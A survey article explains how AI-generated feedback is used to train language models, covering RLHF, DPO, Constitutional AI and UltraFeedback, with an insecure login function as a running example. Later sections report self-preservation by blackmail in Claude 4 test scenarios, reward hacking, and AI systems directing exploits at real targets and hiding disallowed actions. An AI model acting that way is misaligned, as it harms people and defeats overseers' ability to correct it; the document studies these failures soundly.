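# AI-generated feedback as supervision for instruction following, truthfulness and code safety

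## What AI feedback is and what it is meant to supervise

AI feedback consists of labels, scores or critiques that a language model produces and that developers use to train or correct a language model, sometimes the same one. It grew out of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which paid people do the judging. One reason to use a model instead is the expense of repeated human evaluation, which *AI Alignment* (2023), a survey of the field, lists among the obstacles to supervising AI systems. The other reason is human error. The standard training methods assume that people judge answers accurately, but *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) points out that this assumption may fail once models surpass the people who supervise them.

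A language model first learns to predict text, much of it from the web, which includes bad code and popular errors. This training does not settle whether the model will reproduce them, so some further source of judgement is needed. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) give two examples in *Direct Preference Optimization*. A coding assistant should know common programming mistakes so that it can correct them, but still write like the rare good programmer. A model should also know about a misconception that half of all people believe, without repeating it in half of its answers.

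### From judgements to a trained model

Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, set out the recipe that later work varies. People write sample answers and the model learns to imitate them. The model then writes several answers to the same prompt, and raters rank them. Any two ranked answers make a preference pair, one better and one worse. A second network, the reward model, learns to give each answer a number, so that the numbers reproduce the raters' choices. The link between numbers and choices is a logistic formula:

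$$P(A \text{ beats } B \mid x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(x,A) - r(x,B))}}$$

Here $x$ is the prompt and $r(x,A)$ is the reward model's score for answer $A$. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a lead of one point gives about 73%, and a lead of two points about 88%. Training adjusts the reward model to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible. Only the gap between two scores matters, so a score of 3 means that an answer will probably be preferred to one with a score of 1, not that it is good.

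The reward model then stands in for the raters. The model in training, which researchers call the policy and write as $\pi$, answers new prompts, and its weights shift so as to maximise this quantity:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\,y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)$$

The first term is the average score of the policy's answers. The second is a penalty for moving away from $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, a frozen copy of the model from before this stage. $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much two probability distributions differ, and the constant $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. If the policy has become ten times as likely as the starting model to write some answer, the penalty for that answer is about $2.3\beta$ points (the natural logarithm of ten, times $\beta$).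 Rafailov and colleagues justify the penalty on the grounds that the reward model is accurate only on answers like those it learned from, and that an unrestrained policy can collapse onto a few high-scoring answers. The penalty also limits reward hacking, in which a policy raises its score without doing better at what the developer wanted to measure.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) does away with the separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues start from the known solution of the objective above: the best policy takes the starting model's probability for each answer, multiplies it by $e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$, and rescales so that the probabilities sum to one. Solving for the score gives

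$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

where the rescaling factor $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible answer, and far too expensive to compute. But the logistic formula needs only the difference between two scores for the same prompt, so $Z(x)$ cancels. What remains is a loss that a developer can compute straight from a preference pair, with $y_w$ as the better answer, $y_l$ as the worse, and $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$:

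$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)$$

Each DPO training step makes the better answer more likely relative to the worse one, and the updates are largest for pairs that the policy still ranks in the wrong order. The pairs can be collected months in advance, so DPO is simple to run and needs little compute, but the data may then contain no examples of mistakes that the policy starts making later.

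In online reinforcement learning, the policy answers a batch of prompts, a scorer rates the answers, and an update makes the high-scoring ones more likely. The cycle then repeats with the updated policy, often thousands of times. The common algorithms differ in how they decide whether a score is high. Proximal policy optimization (PPO) trains another network to predict the score and favours answers that score above the prediction, while limiting how far one update can change the policy. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) instead samples several answers to the same prompt and compares each answer's score with those of the rest of the group. Lambert explains in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that the score usually applies to the complete answer, not to its separate parts. A program that verifies the answer can replace the reward model as the scorer, and Lambert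 notes that the algorithms stay the same.

An AI judge, a language model that grades another model's answer, can replace the human rater. In *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2024) give a general-purpose model rating instructions, a text and two candidate answers, then read the probabilities it assigns to the tokens "1" and "2". Models tend to favour an answer because of its position, so the researchers run each pair in both orders and average the results. This gives a soft label, such as 60% for one answer and 40% for the other, and the rest of the pipeline stays the same.

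The judge can also score answers directly while the policy trains, without a reward model. Lee and colleagues prompt it for a grade from 1 to 10 and average the possible grades, weighted by the probability the judge assigns to each. For example, a judge that puts 20% on six, 50% on seven and 30% on eight returns 7.1. Direct scoring avoids a problem with reward models, which become less accurate as the policy's answers drift away from the ones they were trained on. A judge can also give written criticism. *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) describes a method in which a model criticises its own answer against a written principle and rewrites it, and the rewritten answers become training examples.

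Bai and colleagues note that ordinary RLHF already relies partly on AI supervision, because a model rather than a person scores each answer during training. With AI feedback, a model also provides the preferences on which the scores are based.

### Three goals and one login function

An answer follows instructions when it does what the user asked, including keeping to explicit limits such as "Write your answer in 2 paragraphs or less" (an example from Ouyang and colleagues). Users may leave part of what they want unstated, and the rater then has to guess it.

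An answer is truthful if its statements about the world are true. Ouyang and colleagues distinguish truthfulness from honesty, because checking honesty would require comparing what a model writes with what it believes, and nobody could determine what it believes. Checking truthfulness requires only the answer and some evidence.

Code safety here means that code has no exploitable weaknesses, which are flaws that let an attacker make a program do something its owner never intended. The Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE) is the standard catalogue of such flaws. Refusing malicious requests is also called safety, but it is a different matter. Bai and colleagues use the example of a user who wants help breaking into a neighbour's wifi, where the right answer contains no code at all. Exploitable weaknesses are a concern when the request is innocent and the user should get the code, so a model that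 refuses every malicious request can still write insecure programs.

Suppose that a user asks for a short login function in Python, at most 40 lines long, followed by two sentences on how the site stores passwords. A model returns this:

```python
import hashlib
import sqlite3

def login(username, password):
    digest = hashlib.sha256(password.encode()).hexdigest()
    db = sqlite3.connect("users.db")
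    query = (f"SELECT id FROM users WHERE username = '{username}' "
             f"AND password_hash = '{digest}'")
    row = db.execute(query).fetchone()
    db.close()
    return row is not None
```

> The database stores each password as a SHA-256 hash instead of plain text. If a user forgets the password, the site can decrypt the hash to recover it.

The answer follows every instruction. The code is in Python and takes 11 lines, and two sentences come after it. The function also works in ordinary use, letting a user in only with the right password.

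The second sentence is false. A hash is a one-way scrambling of the password, with no key to decrypt it. Someone who steals the hashes has to guess passwords, hash each guess and look for a match. A site that hashes its passwords can't send a forgotten one back, so it can only let the user choose a new one.

The code is unsafe because it pastes whatever the visitor typed into the text of the database query. A visitor who enters `alice' --` as the username closes the quotation mark early and turns the rest of the line, password check included, into a comment. The database looks for a user named alice, finds one, and the function returns `True`. This is SQL injection, number 89 in the CWE. The repair is small: put question marks in the query where the values belong and pass the values separately, so that the database never reads them as commands. (A security reviewer would object to the hashing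 as well. SHA-256 is so fast that guessing is cheap, and the code adds no salt, the random value that keeps two users with the same password from having the same hash.)

So the answer follows the instructions but fails on truthfulness and code safety. A second answer might be true and secure but 43 lines long. A preference label records only which answer the rater preferred, not why. If the rater picks the short one, training pushes the policy towards all its features, including the false sentence and the injectable query as much as the brevity.

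Raters can of course record more than a winner. Ouyang and colleagues had theirs mark separately whether an answer met the constraints in the instruction and whether it made things up (insecure code was not on the list), but the reward model learned from the rankings. A rubric, a list of criteria for a judge or program to grade one by one, keeps the grades apart for longer. Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, write the resulting reward as a weighted sum:

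$$r(x,y) = \sum_{k} w_k \, s(c_k, x, y)$$

where $s(c_k, x, y)$ is the grade on criterion $c_k$ and $w_k$ is its weight. The sum can go into the same penalised objective as before, or settle which answer wins a DPO pair. This makes the trade-off visible without removing it. Score each goal as 0 or 1, give instructions a weight of 0.6 and the other two goals 0.2 each, and the insecure answer beats its rival by 0.6 to 0.4. With equal weights it loses by 0.33 to 0.67. Neither total would tell a developer what to fix.

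The three verdicts also rest on different evidence. A short script can count the answer's lines. A judge needs either the right knowledge or a reliable reference to catch the sentence about decryption. Typing in the hostile username and seeing whether the function returns `True` gives better evidence about the query than an opinion does. This is an external check, a test whose result does not rest on a model's opinion alone. The three goals differ a good deal in how often such a check is available.

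### Four meanings of "scaling beyond human judgement"

Researchers often present AI feedback as a way to scale supervision beyond human judgement, but they mean different things by this. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) gives two definitions of scalable oversight. Amodei and colleagues (2016) defined the problem as making good use of a limited amount of human oversight, while Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, defined it as supervising systems that may outperform us at most of the skills a task requires. Several claims fall between these two definitions, and four of them need separate evidence.

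The most modest claim is that AI feedback is cheaper than human feedback of equal quality. In *Lecture 7* of a course on RLHF, Lambert estimates that a human preference label costs $1 to $10 or more, while a model's costs less than a cent. Equal quality is the difficult part. Lambert cites a rule of thumb that human labels are noisy with little bias, while AI labels have little noise and a lot of bias. Noise tends to average out over many thousands of labels, but bias does not. If an AI judge consistently misses a kind of unsafe query that a tired human rater would miss only occasionally, the policy learns that such queries are acceptable.

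A stronger claim is that the judge is more accurate than typical paid raters. This is plausible for the login function, since a contractor who compares chatbot answers may never have heard of SQL injection. But the usual measurement, how often the judge agrees with the raters, cannot establish this, because agreement falls whenever the judge corrects a rater's mistake. Showing that the judge is more accurate requires a more reliable standard than the raters, such as specialists or an external check.

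AI feedback may also help people judge better. *The Superalignment of Superhuman Intelligence with Large Language Models* (2024) distinguishes using a strong model to give the feedback from using a strong critic to assist human annotators, who still make the decision. A critic could point to the line that builds the query and supply a username that breaks it, which a rater with no security training could then try. A natural evaluation would compare people with the critic, people without it, and the model alone, because if the model alone does better than the assisted people, they have added nothing to accuracy.

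The most ambitious claim for AI feedback is that it stays reliable where no person can check it. Several million lines of code that AI agents wrote in a week would be closer to this case than the login function, whose flaw a security engineer would find in a minute. Bai and colleagues say such supervision requires that the supervisor's abilities keep pace with those of the model it supervises and that the supervisor stay aligned with the developers' goals.

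Evidence for this last claim is hard to get, because where nobody can check the answers, nobody can count the judge's errors. Bowman and colleagues work around this with "sandwiching", an idea from a 2021 proposal by Cotra. Researchers choose a task that specialists can check and ordinary participants cannot. The participants supervise the model without help from the specialists, who only grade the outcome at the end. A method that succeeds has worked on a task experts can check, and it is still an inference that it would work on tasks they cannot. *Easy-to-Hard Generalization* (2024) divides those harder tasks into two situations, one where human supervision is missing and one where it exists but is unreliable.

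In practice, using AI feedback to cut the cost of supervision is far more common than using it to oversee models stronger than their supervisors. Lambert says AI feedback has become the default, although leading laboratories still guard their human preference data as a competitive advantage. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* reported in October 2026 that there was no documented case of a frontier laboratory using an oversight protocol designed for such stronger models in production.

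## 2016 to 2022: from human ratings to AI critiques and written principles

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) introduced scalable oversight with a fictional office-cleaning robot that should throw away stray candy wrappers but put stray phones aside for their owners. Its designers want an office that would satisfy the user after a few hours of close inspection. That inspection takes too long to repeat for every training example, so they rely on signs that are quicker to check, such as whether the floor has visible dirt. A robot that learns only from those signs may do well by hiding the mess under a rug.

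Their main proposal was to show the robot its real score on only a small share of its attempts, while still counting its performance on all of them. The robot could request scores for the attempts it would learn most from, and learn which easily observed signs predict the user's verdict. They also suggested training a second model to predict the score and using its predictions for the unscored attempts. Reward models now play much the same role in training chatbots.

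In this version of the problem, careful human inspection gives the right answer but is too expensive to repeat. Much of the later work concerns tasks where even careful inspection may be wrong.

### What human ratings improved

In 2022 Ouyang and colleagues applied human feedback to OpenAI's GPT-3 language model to produce InstructGPT. About 40 contractors supplied the sample answers and rankings. GPT-3 and the largest InstructGPT both had 175 billion parameters, and raters preferred InstructGPT's answers 85% of the time, or 71% when GPT-3's prompt included worked examples. Raters even preferred the answers of an InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the full-size GPT-3. The InstructGPT models also followed explicit limits in the instructions more often than GPT-3 did.

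The evidence on truthfulness was mixed. In tasks such as summarising, where the answer should draw only on a text the user supplies, InstructGPT made up information 21% of the time, against 41% for GPT-3. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that often lead models to repeat common misconceptions, the paper's introduction reports truthful and informative answers at about twice GPT-3's rate. But its results section calls the improvement "small but significant", and the smallest InstructGPT did slightly worse than a GPT-3 of the same size. The improvement was therefore clearer on tasks where raters could check the answer against a text on the screen. Ouyang and colleagues had also told raters to put helpfulness first when labelling the training data, and to prioritise truthfulness and harmlessness only in the final evaluation.

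Raters who produced the training data agreed with each other on which answer was better 72.6% of the time. Raters in a separate group, who had produced none of the data, agreed 77.3% of the time. Random choices would agree 50% of the time. If every pair had one right answer and raters made mistakes independently, 73% agreement would mean that each rater was right about 84% of the time. An AI judge that agrees with a human rater on 73% of pairs is therefore doing about as well as another human would.

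But agreement between raters cannot reveal mistakes they share. Raters who don't know what a hash is could all approve the sentence about decrypting passwords.

### Critiques that help people find flaws

Checking a flaw that someone has pointed out is usually easier than finding it. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) built on this by training models to criticise summaries. Each summary covered one aspect of a text, such as the setting of a story. One summary said a story was set in a medieval kingdom, and the critique was that it should have mentioned that the setting is a video game.

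To create the training data, people wrote summaries, criticised the models' summaries and marked whether the models' critiques were valid and helpful. The researchers then trained a single model to imitate these summaries, critiques and judgements, without reinforcement learning. Because the same model wrote both summaries and critiques, any knowledge available for writing a summary should also have been available for criticising it.

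In the main experiment, people looked for as many flaws as they could in summaries of longer passages. Some worked alone, while others saw up to eight critiques from the model, with the ones it scored as most helpful at the top. The summaries came from the model, from people doing an honest job, and from people who had deliberately planted a subtle flaw. With the critiques, people found about 50% more flaws and took only slightly longer. They reported at least one flaw in 78% of the model's own summaries instead of 54%, and their average rating of those summaries fell from 5.6 to 4.9 out of 7.

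Those numbers would also go up if people accepted bad criticism, which is why the planted flaws matter. People found them 45% of the time with critiques and 27% of the time without, each with a margin of about five points. The people who had planted the flaws judged 71% of the other criticisms valid when the model had helped and 73% when it hadn't, so the extra criticisms were about as sound as the rest. Most of them concerned minor flaws, though, and even with help people missed more than half of the planted ones.

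Saunders and colleagues also compared three abilities of the same model:

- **Writing an answer.** The baseline is the average quality of a single summary.
- **Telling good from bad.** The model writes two summaries and estimates how likely each is to contain a flaw. The researchers keep the one with the lower estimate and measure its quality.
- **Explaining the flaw.** The model writes two summaries and a critique of each. A person judges how serious each criticism is, and the researchers keep the summary with the less serious one.

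If the model could describe every flaw it detected, selecting outputs by its critiques should work about as well as selecting them by its yes-or-no estimates. For summaries, critiques worked less well, and the gap was about the same in small and large models. On artificial tasks, critiques also worked less well for a logic puzzle, but they worked better for addition and multiple-choice reading comprehension.

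Such a gap is a problem for oversight because people can act on an explanation much more safely than on a bare score. Suppose a model rates the login function from the first section as probably flawed, but its critique mentions only the lack of comments. A rater who reads the critique will approve the function, and training will then reward the injectable query, even though the model had information that could have prevented this. The developer could train on the model's score instead, but would then have to trust a score that nobody can check.

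Saunders and colleagues note that hidden knowledge about flaws may not explain the whole gap, because the model might recognise a careless contributor's writing style and mark the summary down without having found anything wrong with it.

The experiment is good evidence that critiques help people notice more flaws. It is weaker evidence about tasks beyond human ability, because people could do this task unaided in about ten minutes and there was no independent standard for a good summary. The main experiment also had no condition in which the model judged the summaries alone, so it could not show whether the people added anything. OpenAI later tried using critiques to help people review code, with a critic called CriticGPT.

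### People and an unreliable assistant

Bowman and colleagues did test the model alone. They ran an early test of sandwiching, in which the model's ability lies between that of ordinary participants and experts. They used two sets of multiple-choice questions. MMLU draws on school, university and professional exams, so most people lack the knowledge to answer many of its questions. QuALITY asks about stories of around 5,000 words. A careful reader can answer its questions, but participants had only five minutes, which is too little time to read the whole story.

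Participants could chat freely with a 52-billion-parameter assistant before answering. Each question had four choices, and the table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Who answered | MMLU | QuALITY, five minutes |
|---|---|---|
| One person alone | 57.2 | 48.6 |
| Model alone, answering directly | 57.2 | 59.2 |
| Model alone, best prompting method | 65.6 | 66.9 |
| One person with the model | 75.4 | 76.8 |
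| Four people with the model, combined vote | 78.0 | 86.0 |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90.0 | 93.5 |

A single person working with the model beat the model's best result by about ten points on both sets, so the people were contributing something. Their notes suggest that they helped by trusting the model on single facts but not on arithmetic or long chains of reasoning. Some asked about each of the four choices as a separate true-or-false question and reset the conversation in between, so that earlier answers could not influence later ones. With the stories, they asked the model for a quotation and then looked it up.

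Several features of the design made success easier. Participants learned the correct answer after each question, which people supervising a model on an unsolved problem could not do. The researchers also removed one of the five original participants from each set because that person's unaided score was higher than the model's best (84% on MMLU and 89% on QuALITY). Sandwiching requires participants who need help, but this step also removed the people the assistant was least likely to help. Finally, the participants only used the model to answer questions and never trained it.

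The assistant also made people overconfident on MMLU. Average confidence rose from 54% to 80%, while accuracy rose from 57% to 75%. Even when the combined vote reached the maximum confidence of 99%, it was right only 81% of the time. Some participants accepted plausible false claims because they didn't know enough to question them. Bowman and colleagues considered plain conversation inadequate for high-stakes use and pointed to more structured methods such as debate, in which a model argues both sides of a question before a human judge.

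### Constitutional AI, step by step

People made the final decision in both of those experiments. In Constitutional AI, Bai and colleagues at Anthropic removed people from one part of the labelling by writing a short list of principles and having a model apply them.

They began with a model trained on human feedback only to be helpful, so it would assist with harmful requests. They gave it about 183,000 prompts designed to draw out harmful answers. After each answer, they asked the model to identify what was harmful in it, following a principle drawn at random from a list of 16, and then to rewrite the answer to remove the harm. They did this four times per prompt, usually with a different principle each time. They then trained a fresh copy of the pretrained model to imitate the rewritten answers, along with ordinary helpful answers to keep it helpful.

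Bai and colleagues found that the critiques were often inaccurate or overstated, yet the rewritten answers were generally less harmful, so a better answer does not prove that the critique before it was correct. Writing a critique first helped small models but made no noticeable difference for large ones. The researchers kept the step mainly because it might show some of the model's reasoning.

The second stage replaced human preference labels with a model's judgments. The newly trained model wrote two answers to each harmful prompt, and a separate judge model picked the less harmful one according to a randomly chosen principle. The judge's probabilities for the two answers served as a soft label. When the judge reasoned step by step first, these probabilities were almost always close to 0% or 100%, so the researchers had to clamp them to between 40% and 60%. Without that limit, the policy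 learned to give more extreme answers. The rest of the process was ordinary RLHF.

Crowdworkers then compared the finished models in conversation and found that, at a given level of helpfulness, the model trained with AI labels was less harmful than one trained on human labels for both helpfulness and harmlessness. The comparison was not quite even, because Bai and colleagues had told these crowdworkers to prefer an answer that explained its objection over one that dodged the question. The workers who produced the older human labels had no such instruction and had tended to reward dodging, so part of the difference probably comes from better instructions rather than from the AI judging better than people.

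Too much training on the AI labels also led to reward hacking. Some models produced overly harsh replies, or responded to most hostile prompts with reassurance that the user was "valid, valued, and cared for".

The method still relied heavily on human work. People labeled all 135,296 comparisons for helpfulness, which taught the model to do what users asked. They also wrote the principles, the worked examples that guided the judge and 42,496 of the harmful prompts (a model wrote the rest). Bai and colleagues expected that AI feedback could eventually replace the helpfulness labels too, but they did not try it. The experiment showed that an AI judge could fit into the standard training process and, for reducing harm, produce a model that people preferred. Because the principles concerned harm, it did not show that a model could supply reliable labels for instruction following, factual accuracy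 or secure code.

### How far training on a constitution carries over

Anthropic kept the approach but replaced its constitution. *How Anthropic teaches Claude to be "good"* (Axios, 2026) describes the earlier constitution as relying more on explicit principles and guardrails than on judgement in particular situations. Its successor, *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), describes in detail the values and behaviour that Anthropic intends for its Claude models.

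Neither document can list every situation, so the training needs to carry over to new ones. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) studied a case where it had not. Claude 4 models, acting as agents in fictional scenarios, sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. Nearly all of their harmlessness training had consisted of ordinary chats without tool use.

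Researchers tried to fix this by training the model on scenarios much like the test. An AI judge filtered about 10,000 examples, keeping those in which the model had behaved well. Training on these lowered misconduct across three kinds of scenario only from 22% to 15%. Selecting examples with Anthropic's own reward model, which the researchers believe was a poor judge of such situations, worked even worse. Training on examples in which the model also reasoned about its ethical obligations lowered the rate to about 3%. But training on near-copies of the test did not reduce bad behaviour in separate audits, so a developer who looked only at the test would have thought the problem was solved.

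A dataset much less like the test, in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the model gives advice, worked better. It matched the best result from the near-copies with about one twenty-eighth as much text, and the model trained on it also did better in the audits. In the most important step in making the data, which resembled the method of Bai and colleagues, Claude reread each answer beside the relevant part of the constitution and rewrote it. Without this step, the misconduct rate was 19%, about nineteen times as high as with it.

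Training on documents about the constitution and on stories of well-behaved AIs also helped. In another experiment, it cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, and Kutasov and colleagues found that the benefits lasted through later reinforcement learning. They worked mainly with small and mid-sized models and do not claim that these methods would stop a model from learning to reward hack if its training encouraged reward hacking.

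Seven months later, Lindsey reported in *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) that Claude and other AI systems had directed cyber exploits at real people and systems and had tried to cover up disallowed actions. These incidents are consistent with the findings of Kutasov and colleagues, who warn that their tests cannot rule out harmful behaviour in situations the tests do not cover. Lindsey also reported that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, which leaves less for a person or an AI judge to check.

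## 2023 to 2024: one AI judge scores the whole answer

Constitutional AI still relied on people to label which answers were more helpful. Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2024) gave that job to a model as well. Their dataset, *ULTRAFEEDBACK*, first released in October 2023, contains GPT-4's ratings of about 256,000 answers for instruction following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. They built it for open-source developers, who had little preference data because human labels were so expensive.

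### How GPT-4 rated the answers

UltraFeedback draws its 63,967 prompts from six public datasets. About 40,000 are chat and instruction prompts, half of them from ShareGPT, a collection of conversations with ChatGPT. To cover truthfulness, Cui and colleagues added all of TruthfulQA's questions and the training questions from FalseQA, which rest on false premises. Most of the other prompts came from FLAN, a large set of language tasks. TruthfulQA is no longer a fair test of a model trained on UltraFeedback, because the model has already been trained on its questions. The researchers removed 48 overlaps with the three test sets they used and advised other developers to check their own.

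Four models, picked at random from a pool of 17, answered each prompt. The pool ranged from GPT-4 down to the much weaker Pythia-12B. It included several sizes of the same model family, which write in a similar style but differ in quality, because a reward model could otherwise have learned to recognise the style of strong models instead of the quality of their answers. Each model also received a randomly chosen principle to follow, such as sticking to known facts or stating its confidence as a percentage.

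GPT-4 then rated every answer from 1 to 5 on each of the four qualities. For instruction following, a 5 meant that the answer met every requirement, and a 3 could mean that it achieved the user's goal but ignored a restriction. A truthful answer had to fit the prompt and real-world knowledge without contradicting itself. An honest answer expressed doubt where it was justified. The researchers judged honesty on datasets with reference answers, so that GPT-4 could compare an answer's confidence with its correctness.

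To make the ratings more consistent, Cui and colleagues asked GPT-4 about each quality separately, described what each score from 1 to 5 meant, and required a written reason for each score. They also put all four answers into one prompt so that GPT-4 would score them by the same standard. In a separate pass, GPT-4 took one answer at a time, wrote advice on improving it and gave it an overall score out of 10.

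To turn the ratings into training data, the researchers averaged each answer's four scores and compared the averages. Four answers make six possible pairs, or about 384,000 for the whole dataset. The final number was 340,025, presumably because tied answers have no winner. The reward model learned from these pairs with a slightly altered version of the usual loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l) - m\big)$$

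The margin $m$ grows with the gap between the two average ratings, so a clear winner must beat its rival by more than a narrow winner must before the loss becomes small.

Averaging discards much of what the separate ratings recorded. Suppose that GPT-4 gives the login answer from the first section 5 for instruction following, 2 for truthfulness, 4 for honesty and 5 for helpfulness, an average of 4. A true but overlong and less helpful answer might get 3, 5, 4 and 3, which averages 3.75. The answer with the false sentence wins, and the reward model never learns that it lost on truthfulness. The injectable query doesn't affect the result at all, because none of the four ratings covers security. (Later researchers tested ratings of this kind against checklists written for each prompt.)

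Some evidence suggests that separate ratings helped. Cui and colleagues trained one reward model on the averaged ratings and another on the overall scores, adding the same human-labelled data to both. They tested how often each model agreed with human preferences. On WebGPT, a question-answering dataset that neither had trained on, the model trained on averaged ratings agreed 65.2% of the time and the other 62.0%. On three other datasets, the two models were within about one percentage point of each other. But GPT-4 rated four answers at once for the separate ratings and one at a time for the overall scores, so it is unclear which difference mattered.

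The researchers used the better reward model to train UltraLM, a chat model with 13 billion parameters, by reinforcement learning. UltraLM's average win rate against two older OpenAI models rose from 52.9% to 69.7%, as judged by GPT-4. Because GPT-4 had also supplied the training labels, the researchers had three students judge a sample of the comparisons. The students favoured the trained model 64.3% of the time, compared with 67.3% for GPT-4 on the same pairs.

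Those averages are close partly because two disagreements cancelled out. On one set of prompts, GPT-4 gave the model a win rate of 61.0% and people gave it 46.3%. On another, GPT-4 gave it 57.1% and people gave it 68.1%. The training had little effect on factual knowledge. The share of correct answers rose from 50.8% to 52.5% on TriviaQA, a trivia test, and from 19.4% to 22.1% on Natural Questions, which uses questions people had typed into Google.

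### What the truthfulness rating rests on

GPT-4 could not look anything up while rating, and the 40,000 chat and instruction prompts had no reference answers. For those, it could compare an answer with the prompt and the three other answers, but otherwise its truthfulness rating relied on what it had learned in training.

This can work well when the judge is more accurate than the model it grades, as GPT-4 usually was compared with Pythia-12B. It fails when both models make the same factual error. If GPT-4 had wrongly accepted that a website can decrypt a password hash, it would have given the false sentence in the login answer full marks and marked down an answer that correctly denied it. Training would then have made the policy more likely to repeat the false claim. A written reason for the score would probably not have helped, because it would have relied on the same error.

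A judge can still catch some of the kinds of errors it makes itself. A model that makes an arithmetic mistake may get the sum right when it checks the working, because checking is a second attempt. But the output doesn't show whether an error came from a slip or a false belief, so a developer cannot tell from a high truthfulness rating which errors the judge could detect.

Cui and colleagues ran into a related problem with coding, maths and logic tasks, where GPT-4 and the students disagreed about how often UltraLM lost or tied. The researchers therefore asked an expert to work out the correct answers. Judged against those answers, UltraLM won 42.1% of the comparisons, tied 26.3% and lost 31.6%. This was close to the students' verdicts, whereas GPT-4 had reported more losses and fewer ties. At about the same time, other researchers were starting to make AI judges less dependent on their own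 knowledge by having them retrieve documents and check each claim against what they found.

### AI labels against human labels

Lee and colleagues tested how much quality a developer loses by using AI labels instead of human ones. Cui and colleagues' results don't show this, because they did not train a matching policy on human labels alone. Lee and colleagues took existing human preference datasets, had the largest of Google's PaLM 2 models label the same pairs, and trained one reward model on each set of labels. They then used each reward model to train a copy of the smallest PaLM 2 model.

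The tasks were summarising Reddit posts, holding a helpful conversation and responding harmlessly to risky requests. Human evaluators ranked the results without knowing which model had written them. Both kinds of feedback made the summaries longer, from an average of 132 characters to more than 160. People tend to prefer longer answers, so Lee and colleagues also estimated the win rates at equal length. In the table, the starting model is the policy before reinforcement learning, and the figures are percentages.

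| Comparison | Summaries | Summaries, equal length | Helpful chat | Helpful chat, equal length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI feedback beats starting model | 71 | 59 | 63 | 61 |
| Human feedback beats starting model | 73 | 61 | 64 | 61 |
| AI feedback beats human feedback | 50 | 47 | 52 | 50 |
| AI feedback from a judge of the policy's size beats starting model | 68 | 59 | – | – |
| Direct scoring by a small judge beats starting model | 74 | 65 | 66 | – |

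AI and human feedback did about equally well on the first two tasks. On the third task, evaluators rated 88% of answers harmless after training with AI feedback, 76% after training with human feedback and 64% before training with either. Length accounted for more than half of the apparent improvement in summaries with either kind of feedback.

The tie is a little surprising, because the reward model trained on AI labels was worse at predicting human preferences. For helpful chat, it agreed with new human judgements 67.8% of the time, compared with 76.0% for the one trained on human labels. Lee and colleagues concluded that a reward model's accuracy is an imperfect guide to the policy it will produce, and that developers need to train the policy and have people evaluate it. Combining AI and human labels was no better than using human labels alone.

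The study gives little evidence about truthfulness. The researchers noticed that the human-feedback policy sometimes made up details in its summaries, such as an author's age, where the AI-feedback policy did not. But when people compared 70 examples without knowing which policy wrote each summary, the difference in accuracy was not statistically significant.

The last two rows of the table concern whether the judge has to be stronger than the policy, a question that matters more for scaling. When the smallest PaLM 2 model labelled the summaries instead of the largest, the win rate over the starting model fell from 71% to 68%, a drop that was not statistically significant. Direct scoring uses the judge's grade from 1 to 10 as the reward. With a small judge, evaluators preferred its summaries to those of the policy trained on the small judge's labels 60% of the time.

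For helpful chat, the judge was an exact copy of the starting model, yet the trained model beat the starting model 66% of the time. This is possible because a model's answers vary in quality from one attempt to the next. If the model can recognise its better attempts, training can make them more common without adding new knowledge. That may be enough to improve clarity or completeness, but it would not correct a consistent factual error that the model makes both when it writes and when it grades.

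### Learning from a judge or imitating it

Open-source developers usually trained a chat model in two stages. The model first imitated answers written by GPT-3.5, then learned from preferences supplied by the stronger GPT-4. Any improvement in the second stage could have come from learning from preferences, or simply from switching to a better source of training data. Sharma, Keh and colleagues tried to separate these explanations in *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models* (NeurIPS 2024).

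They used about 46,000 ShareGPT prompts and trained several open models, including Llama and Mistral, in three ways:

- The model imitated GPT-3.5's answers to all the prompts.
- It imitated GPT-3.5's answers to 10% of the prompts, then learned from GPT-4's preferences on the other 90% through direct preference optimization. In each pair, one answer came from GPT-3.5 and the other from the model itself.
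- It imitated GPT-4's answers to all the prompts.

GPT-4 scored each model by comparing its answers to 805 new instructions with an older OpenAI model's answers. Preference training beat imitation of GPT-3.5 by more than ten percentage points for most models. But imitating GPT-4 did as well as preference training or better for every model tested. When a model had already been trained to imitate GPT-4, training it on GPT-4's preferences added little or no gain. The pattern was similar with Anthropic's Claude in GPT-4's place. Some of the benefit that developers had credited to AI feedback therefore came from using a judge stronger than the model that had written the imitation data.

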